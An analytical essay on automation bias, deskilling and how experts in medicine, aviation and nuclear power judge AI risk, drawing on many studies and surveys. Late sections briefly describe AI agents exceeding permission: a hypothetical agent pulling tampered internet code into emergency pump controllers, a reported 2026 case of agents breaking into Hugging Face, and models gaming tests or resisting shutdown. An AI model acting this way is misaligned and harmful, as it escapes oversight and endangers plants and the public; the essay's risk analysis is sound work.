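If competence protects against AI errors, experienced people should catch more of them. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and put each in a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had written but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

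| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

With good advice, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that it no longer needed its expensive senior staff. With bad advice, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. On average, a very experienced reader overcame between five and six of 12 bad suggestions, and a beginner overcame two or three.

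We probably can't infer the size of the effect in a real clinic from this experiment. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a product it had bought. The radiologists also had no patient waiting for the result. The table compares bad advice with good advice, so some of the loss comes from no longer being given the right answer.

Other studies mostly agree. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds that AI estimates swayed a senior resident were 0.09 times those for a junior. If a junior were swayed half the time, a senior would be swayed about 8 per cent of the time. With only 20 residents, the true effect could be much smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of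 medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

Experience may stop helping at some point, though. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 real ECGs and found that doctors changed about 30 per cent of the computer's readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 per cent, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 per cent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4 per cent. The study doesn't establish which changes were right, so the most experienced doctors may have been complacent, or the mid-career doctors may have made unnecessary changes.

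Experts presumably do better because they can compare the AI's answer with one of their own. If so, their advantage should be greatest on familiar problems and shrink on unusual ones where they have no firm view. For example, a reactor engineer who has reviewed fifty cooling systems may have no better intuition than a novice about a design that uses molten salt.

### Advice from a language model

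Unlike an ECG machine, a language model can give wrong advice in confident, well-organised prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that had tested it directly.

Good advice from a language model helps doctors. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors decided how to handle chest pain with help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to Stein, their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

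Some evidence from real clinics, however, suggests that experts don't simply adopt an AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. If the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who worked without it. The researchers trained a program to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

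This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the specialists catch errors, because the researchers looked for a general shift across many notes, and a few badly misled decisions might not produce one. The specialists also examined their patients in person, which gave them evidence that someone reading a written case doesn't have.

Doctors are usually confident that they stay in charge. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study of trainee family doctors, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Three trainees admitted that a model's output had once nearly swayed them. Some thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more at risk. They may be right, but what doctors say in an interview may not predict how they would act, since the pilots in the simulator had also given the right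 answer on paper.

### How a better AI can let more errors through

Most of these experiments used AI that was wrong much more often than a good modern tool. Better tools make fewer mistakes, but they also give people less reason to check. This example uses invented figures to show how the two effects can combine.

A plant uses AI to sort 1,000 maintenance items, and an engineer reviews every one. The first AI system is wrong on 50. The engineer knows it is unreliable, so she reads carefully and misses only 10 of the 50. Then the plant buys a better system that is wrong on 20. After a few good months she skims, and misses 16 of the 20.

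| | First AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the engineer catches | 40 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 16 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |

Although the better AI makes 60 per cent fewer mistakes, the number of mistakes that reach the plant rises by 60 per cent. The engineer would have to catch at least half of the better AI's mistakes to keep that number from rising.

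Her manager would find this hard to see, because the plant's records show the errors she corrected but not the ones she missed. Her corrections have fallen from 40 to 4, so the AI seems to have become ten times better, when it is only two and a half times better.

The result depends on the numbers. If the new system made only 5 errors in 1,000, fewer would get through than before even if nobody checked anything. An excellent AI system that nobody checks can therefore be safer than a mediocre one with an alert reviewer. The problem arises when an AI is reliable enough that people check it less carefully, but not reliable enough to go unchecked. Stein makes a similar point about a review tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, whose worst failures may come after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

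### Losing the skill

The engineer could still catch the errors if she went back to reading carefully, but after some years without practice she might lose that ability.

The best-known evidence from 2025 concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4 per cent. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

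The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the drop of about a fifth may partly reflect different patients or busier clinics. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill learned over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become complacent and got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In either case, if a centre's AI broke down, its doctors would perform worse for a while than they did before it bought the AI.

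Stein uses the crash of Air France Flight 447 to show how fragile a little-used skill can be. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't carry out the manual recovery the situation needed, and 228 people died. Stein warns against attributing the whole accident to automation bias. For one thing, the pilots were flying the aircraft themselves, so they weren't following bad advice from the automation.

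### Months instead of seconds

A pilot has seconds to respond to an engine fire, and a doctor may have minutes. A nuclear licensing review takes months or years, so reviewers may not behave like the pilots.

Stein thinks the slower pace helps in some ways. Reviewers have time to open the source document, several people look at the same application, and each decision needs written reasons that others can challenge. But the experiments he cites on time pressure concern risky choices in general, and their results are mixed. In one set, time pressure had little effect on people's choices when they could only gain, and more when they could lose. He concludes that time protects reviewers only if they keep reasoning independently. A reviewer can meet the requirement for written reasons by pasting in the AI's reasons without reviewing the application.

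Slow work has its own dangers. Trust in the AI can build up over years, and people may be tempted to accept an AI summary of a long application because nobody can keep the whole document in mind. The organisation may stop practising the work the AI does, and each reviewer may assume that a colleague has checked the AI's output.

The reviewer's task is harder than the pilot's for two more reasons. First, a pilot can check five indicators at a glance, while confirming that a 208-page chapter leaves nothing out could take weeks, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. Second, reviewers get poor feedback on their mistakes. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading may see the patient get worse, but a reviewer who misses a wrong assumption about emergency pumps may not find out before retiring, because the pumps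 may not be needed until later.

All this is a forecast. The trials in Skitka's first experiment took each student about 67 minutes in total, and Stein acknowledges that direct evidence on AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because the practice is new. Reviewers might be more careful than he fears, and finding out would take a study that followed them for a year or two.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested professional reactor operators in a realistic simulator and reported in 2020 that they did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at coping when it fails. This suggests that results from students may not apply to trained crews. But the experiment tested conventional plant automation, so it doesn't show how operators would respond to plausible advice from a language model. That question will matter more if Morrow and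 Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, are right that new reactors will rely more on automation and change what operators do.

American guidance already makes reactor designers justify what they automate and show that operators can take over when automation fails. Stein points out that this guidance covers the companies the NRC regulates, not the agency's own reviews. He wants the NRC to ask itself the same questions before it gives its reviewers AI.

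### Do the remedies work?

His main proposal is that a qualified person should form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. He would require this only for findings that matter for safety, because doing it for everything would cancel most of the time saved. The proposal follows from evidence that people stop looking once they have an answer. But it isn't enough by itself. In several medical studies, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the computer's went on to replace a right answer with a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Writing down the first judgment keeps a record of such cases, and a plant could then send every disagreement to someone else, so that the reviewer can't quietly change her mind.

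Warnings about automation bias have limited effect. Skitka tested several on 144 students, who each received six false instructions from an automated aid. Students with ordinary training obeyed 3.84 of them on average. Telling students that they *must* verify every instruction lowered the number to 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance, and adding the word "Verify" to each message had no effect. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them lowered it to 2.59, about a third below ordinary training. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, probably because students had no reminder to check when the aid sent no message.

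Practice with real failures seems to work better than being told about them. Stein reports from a review of the research that aviation training reduces automation bias more when instructors make the system fail without warning, although some bias remains. Nuclear crews already rehearse pipe breaks in simulators, and an instructor could easily add a tool that presents wrong diagnoses as certain. Stein proposes that document reviewers do some reviews without AI on a fixed schedule, which would also preserve their skill.

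The evidence that personal accountability reduces errors is mixed. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. When the same researchers and a colleague tried to make professional pilots feel accountable, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally responsible did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Requiring a named signature on each finding takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably won't make a complacent reviewer vigilant, particularly if her manager complains whenever her disagreement with the AI delays the schedule.

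Adding a second reviewer, the remedy nuclear organisations would try first, didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment with 144 students. Half of the crews had two members, both responsible for watching the instruments, and they made as many errors as people working alone. This wasn't quite a fair test of nuclear practice, because the second student also had a page of multiplication to do and both looked at the same screen with the same messages. An independent reviewer who works from the original documents might do much better.

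Judging by the reactor scenario, showing people the evidence looks more promising than explaining the AI's reasoning. A tool for sorting defect reports could print the technician's own words, the pump's recent temperatures and the AI's label together, in type of the same size. Stein also wants every AI finding to link to its source. Reviewers may not click the link, so for the most important findings it would be better to show the passage itself.

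Whatever remedy an organisation chooses, it needs to know whether its reviewers are still catching errors. Stein suggests tracking how often they accept the AI's recommendations and treating a fall in corrections as a possible early warning. But acceptance rates can't distinguish a better AI from worse checking. In the invented example, corrections would have fallen from 40 to 16 because the AI improved, even if the engineer had stayed as alert as ever.

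His other suggestion, a blind test with planted errors, can show whether an engineer is alert or complacent. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the plant hid 20 errors among the 1,000 items, the alert engineer would find about 16 and the complacent one about 4. Planted errors may also help keep the engineer alert. With the better AI she meets a real error only once in 50 items, and 20 planted ones would double that rate. The plant would have to remove all the planted errors before anyone acted on them.

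## Do experts in high-hazard fields underrate the dangers of AI?

To find out whether an engineer underrates the danger of an AI tool, researchers would need her own estimate of the danger and a better one to compare it with. Planted errors can show how many of the tool's mistakes she catches, but not how dangerous she thinks it is. No published survey seems to have asked reactor engineers for such an estimate. Some studies instead ask where plants could use AI, as *Feasibility study on artificial intelligence technologies* (Nygren, 2023) does for the Nordic countries. The closest evidence comes from nuclear security staff, aviation professionals and power grid specialists.

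Verma and Williams (2025) point out in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that nobody has properly documented even basic facts, such as how people in the nuclear sector use AI and who among them understands both AI and reactors. They worry that AI will introduce new kinds of failure and weaken the skills of operators, regulators and researchers. They propose a global observatory to spot such changes early, and want people to declare their use of AI in all nuclear work, as researchers now do in scientific papers. The paper includes no survey, so it doesn't show whether plant staff share these worries.

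### What nuclear security staff worry about

Dudenhoeffer (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*, surveyed people connected with bodies such as the IAEA and the World Institute for Nuclear Security. When asked for their three biggest concerns about using AI, respondents most often named data leaks, bad data and loss of privacy. They also saw the exposure of sensitive information as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. A few added that they had no real need for it, and one wanted to preserve human skills.

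The survey is weak evidence that nuclear experts worry too much about leaks and too little about accidents. Many of the respondents worked in security, where preventing leaks is part of the job. The sample was also small, as Dudenhoeffer acknowledges, and a ranking doesn't measure how large each concern is. Someone could put leaks first and still think that a wrong answer about an emergency pump would be extremely dangerous.

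About half of the respondents rated their own understanding of AI as average, and many of the rest rated it as good or very good. Nobody tested their understanding, so we don't know whether these ratings were accurate.

### Trusting a tool's answer

The most direct evidence on tool error is a survey at a 2023 conference on nuclear instruments and control rooms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports what attendees thought of the team's app, which diagnoses faults in a plant's large water pumps and shows the user some of the evidence. Respondents would probably be comfortable acting on the app's advice without understanding the algorithm, as long as it gave them enough information to trust the recommendation.

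This isn't necessarily careless. Few engineers could explain every circuit in a flow meter, but they can trust it because somebody has calibrated it and they know how far its readings tend to drift. By the same standard, an engineer should want to know how often the app is wrong, and in which conditions. She might trust it without knowing either, because the screen is clear and the graphs look plausible.

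People who study AI for nuclear plants know that it makes mistakes. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish regulator, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) list poor data and the difficulty of validating models and explaining their answers among the main challenges. They still recommend that the industry continue to adopt AI.

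Engineers may also have good reasons to rate the danger low. Fierce Network's *AI + Nuclear*, an article from 2024, asked whether AI inside a plant could lead to the next meltdown. Bob Johnson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, answered no, because engineers had solved the problem of controlling a reactor long before AI and have no reason to use it there. An NRC spokesman, Scott Burnell, said the agency had received no applications to use AI for safety-related purposes. (Johnson is not a safe guide to reactors in general. In the article he describes Fukushima as a plant with two reactors, but it had six.)

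Johnson's argument is sound for the reactor controls. If an engineer is unconcerned because a separate network, qualified equipment and an automatic shutdown stand between an AI tool and the core, she has based her judgment of the risk on those barriers. An outsider who imagines a chatbot operating the control rods has probably overestimated the risk.

The argument is weaker when AI is used for advice. Burnell's examples of AI uses that don't directly affect safety included drafting licence applications and analysing a plant's risks. A mistaken risk analysis could delay a repair to an emergency pump, just as the wrong label on the oil leak did. If engineers underrate tool error, they probably do so in this kind of work, where the harm comes months later and through somebody else's decision.

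A nuclear plant could check quite easily whether its engineers underrate the dangers of an AI tool. Before testing the tool on 1,000 old defect reports, it could ask them to predict how many reports the tool will label wrongly, and how many of those errors will involve safety equipment. If they predict 5 wrong labels and the tool makes 20, they have underrated its error rate by a factor of four. They might equally predict 40, which would mean they had overrated the error rate and that outsiders who call them complacent were wrong.

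### Expecting other people to lose their skills

Experts in aviation recognise the danger of relying too much on AI. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey that closed in January 2024. The agency asked 231 aviation professionals to rate eight hypothetical uses of AI from 1 to 7, according to how comfortable they were with each, how much they trusted it and whether they would accept it.

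The average comfort rating was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Respondents gave the highest rating, 4.88, to AI that assigns airlines to airport terminals, which has little to do with safety. They gave the lowest, 3.62, to AI that takes over an air traffic controller's work, and were convinced that controllers who no longer practised would be unable to take over if the system failed. Of the 231 professionals, 171 (74 per cent) rejected at least one of the eight uses, although the figure in the report's summary is two thirds.

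These answers show that respondents don't think AI is harmless, but the scores don't measure perceived danger very well, because they mix safety with privacy, fairness and job security. For example, the second-lowest rating went to a system that monitors a pilot's body for signs of overload, and many of the objections were about personal intrusion. EASA also recruited partly through its own AI network, and three quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI, so their views may well differ from those of an airline mechanic who has never thought about the subject.

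The European and international pilots' associations take a similar position (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). They want AI to support pilots without replacing them, and they want training that maintains pilots' core skills. They have jobs to protect, but the evidence on lost skills suggests that their concern about skills is reasonable. Dudenhoeffer, who once qualified as a nuclear engineer, raises the same problem for nuclear plants. He compares it to that of a driver who is used to automatic braking and suddenly has to manage without it.

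Experts might believe all this and still be wrong about themselves. The professionals in EASA's survey were judging imaginary situations, and some of the German trainee doctors thought that the risk lay mainly with younger or less experienced colleagues. The best evidence that skilled people misjudge what AI does to their own work comes from programming. In the 2025 trial that Guerra and Khlaaf cite, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Take a task that would need 100 minutes without AI:

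| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What the developers predicted | 76 |
| What they believed after finishing | 80 |
| What METR measured | 119 |

They still thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The slowdown is probably out of date now. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers who had returned from the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back some of the tasks they would have had to do without it.

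Neither trial involved reactor engineers or measured safety, and misjudging one's speed is a different mistake from misjudging how many errors one has missed. Still, the developers misjudged their speed even though they could have timed themselves. A reviewer seldom learns what she has missed, so she is unlikely to judge her own vigilance more accurately than they judged their speed.

Blind tests with planted errors could settle whether reviewers underestimate how many errors they miss. Before the test, each reviewer would predict how many of 20 errors she will find and how many her colleagues will find. Suppose the average prediction is 16 for the reviewer herself and 12 for her colleagues, and the group then averages 8. On average, the reviewers would have underestimated how many errors both they and their colleagues miss, and by more for themselves.

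### When the model itself is the danger

There is even less evidence about dangerous models. No one seems to have surveyed reactor staff on how likely they think a model is to help an attacker or exceed its authority.

A systems safety engineer who has designed safety cases and now works mostly on autonomous machines wrote in 2026 that many colleagues assume their existing methods will carry over easily to advanced AI, and that many others refuse to accept that AI risk is a problem at all. This is one practitioner's impression, without a count of how many colleagues hold each view. The engineer also campaigns on extreme risks from AI and may remember dismissive colleagues more easily than thoughtful ones.

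The engineer also criticises AI safety researchers, saying that they are right to doubt that the old methods are enough, but that some ignore everything other industries know about independent checks and the authority to stop. Yet the engineer argues that a drone that follows its instructions too literally and a frontier model that games its tests fail in much the same way, and that mainly the vocabulary differs. This argument comes fairly close to the assumption the engineer criticises in colleagues.

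Larger studies of AI risk have asked other kinds of expert. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events on general questions. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months without coming much closer to agreement.

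The specialists expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025. The superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress more, which is a reason to give their low estimates of extinction risk less weight. It doesn't show that those estimates were wrong, because a very capable model might still be safe.

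That comparison didn't treat reactor engineers as a separate group. Like the superforecasters, they may know less about AI than specialists do, but the institute chose the superforecasters for their record of accurate predictions, which a typical engineer doesn't have. Reactor engineers have also spent their careers thinking about disasters, which might make them more or less worried about AI than the superforecasters are.

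MIT's more recent *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* produced much more alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 experts on AI risks using the Delphi method, in which a panel usually answers the same questions more than once and sees a summary of the group's answers in between. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, if companies and governments took no extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or less tangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. With practical, affordable precautions, five of the risks remained above 10 per cent.

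It is hard to know what these figures add up to. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = about 85 per cent.

If they all had the same cause, it could be as low as 10 per cent. The categories overlap a good deal (dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, for example), so the panel's answers imply a figure somewhere in between. Some of the harms, such as very large fraud losses, might also happen without AI.

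The panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, and people who think a risk is small seldom choose to work on it. The study also provides little evidence about nuclear plants, because it rated how exposed different parts of the economy are using categories that grouped power companies with shops and warehouses. An engineer who disagreed with the panel about her own plant might do so because she knows more about it.

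Even AI experts can be unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments that AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them, including graduate students. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This might mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people read more about them. Most reactor engineers have presumably had less contact with these ideas than the respondents. If learning the arguments does make people worry, the engineers' lack of concern is weak evidence that the danger is small.

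Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the answer. Researchers could instead ask engineers about smaller events with clear outcomes. At the start of 2026, for example, they could have asked how likely it was that an AI developer's test agents would break into an outside company that year. Researchers could learn little from one such question, because an event correctly rated at 5 per cent can still happen. With a hundred such questions, they could check whether the events that engineers rated at 5 per cent happened about 5 per cent of the time or closer to 20 per cent.

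### Two kinds of specialist look at a relay

Deliberate attacks were a threat to power systems before AI. For *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Cybervulnerability Impact Assessment for Energy Critical Infrastructure*, Gallardo, Erbes and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 people recruited through Idaho National Laboratory between November 2021 and April 2022. Some were experts in running energy systems, mostly engineers, and the others researched computer security. Each described how they would assess the harm a flaw in a piece of grid equipment could do.

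The researchers didn't find the stark difference they expected. An energy engineer explained that the people who install a protective relay see it as a device that measures voltage and current and cuts off a circuit when needed. Attackers see the same relay as a computer, the engineer said, and anyone who gets past its protections can make it do whatever a computer can do. A security specialist understood why an open connection that would be a flaw in a consumer gadget might be essential for repairing equipment in a power station.

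The two groups differed in the details. Of the seven participants who talked about how an attacker might exploit a flaw, the five security specialists asked how easy it would be, while the two energy specialists asked whether it was possible at all. According to Gallardo and colleagues, the security specialists generally thought about how an attacker would get in and what he could change, and the energy specialists about the whole system and who would lose power.

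Seven people are too few to support a general rule. The participants described their usual approach rather than rating the same flaws, so the study can't show that either group underestimated anything. It wasn't about AI, and everyone in it had worked with the other kind of specialist. Gallardo and colleagues think that people without that experience might differ more. The encouraging interpretation is that engineers can learn to think like an attacker by working alongside people who already do.

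As AI improves, it matters more how easy an attack would be. Pumps fail at fairly steady rates, so an engineer can estimate a pump's reliability from old records and use the figure for years. But a relay flaw that only a few experts could exploit in 2022 might be within reach of a much less skilled attacker with a capable model in 2026. The engineer's original assessment may have been correct, but the risk would have grown even though nothing at the plant had changed.

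### Engineers who worry, and outsiders who can't say why

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI in hazardous industries comes from safety engineers. One is Khlaaf, who wrote the AI Now Institute's report with Guerra. Both have worked on assessing software for nuclear plants. Bloomfield and Rushby are specialists in critical software. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, by Chae, Kim and Koo (2024) of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, examines how an AI system that helps operators could become a target for attack.

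This shows that not everyone in the profession is complacent. We can't infer from it what the typical engineer thinks, because people who write papers about a danger are more worried about it than most. But it does suggest that someone can understand reactors and also worry about AI, and the critics' training helps them describe what might go wrong.

Outsiders sometimes can't name the specific failure they fear. *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, quotes Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society, who said that automating processes with less human feedback "feels like a recipe for disaster", then added, "I couldn't say what exactly could go wrong". An engineer would reasonably ask which failure she has in mind and which barriers it would have to get past. But the designers of Three Mile Island had not analysed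 the failure that melted its core, so being unable to name a failure is poor evidence that there isn't one.

In the same article Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, more specifically listed bad data, reliance on models that people don't fully understand, and unexpected behaviour in extraordinary situations. Håkansson and Blackett's list for the Swedish regulator is quite similar. Where critics and the industry both describe particular failures of a tool, they disagree less about what could happen than about how far the plant's other protections would contain it. The judgement of engineers who know the plant deserves more weight on that question.

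### Where knowledge of the plant runs out

Nuclear engineers have an advantage only when a hazard acts through systems they understand. They know how a pump fails, how long the core can go without cooling and which alarms are reliable, but they don't have comparable knowledge of how a supplier writes its software, what attackers can now do or how an AI lab's newest model behaves when it isn't monitored.

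In a hypothetical case, a supplier uses an AI agent to update the controllers on a plant's two emergency pumps. Without permission, the agent adds code it needs from the internet, which an attacker has tampered with. The supplier's staff approve the update because it passes their tests, and a technician carries it into the plant on a portable drive. The one-way link that protects the plant's network doesn't stop the tampered code, because the plant needs a way to bring in legitimate updates.

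The plant's engineers then test the pumps properly and record no failures in 300 starts. But a flaw triggered on a particular date would pass every test before that date and then stop both pumps together. The engineers' competence might lead them to guard against such a common-cause failure by insisting on a different controller for one pump. They would be much less likely to find the tampered code, or to know that the agent had gone looking for it.

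Some hazards come from AI systems that the plant hasn't bought. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face wasn't running. If an agent did the same to a power company, the company's engineers would have had no chance to assess the model beforehand, and decades of experience with reactors wouldn't have made them aware that it existed.

Being unable to assess a hazard is different from underrating it. An engineer who cannot assess a supplier's software during a safety review can write "not assessed" and call in a software expert, much as INSAG suggested for software design in 1991. She underrates the hazard if she writes "low" because she has never seen it happen in twenty years at the plant.
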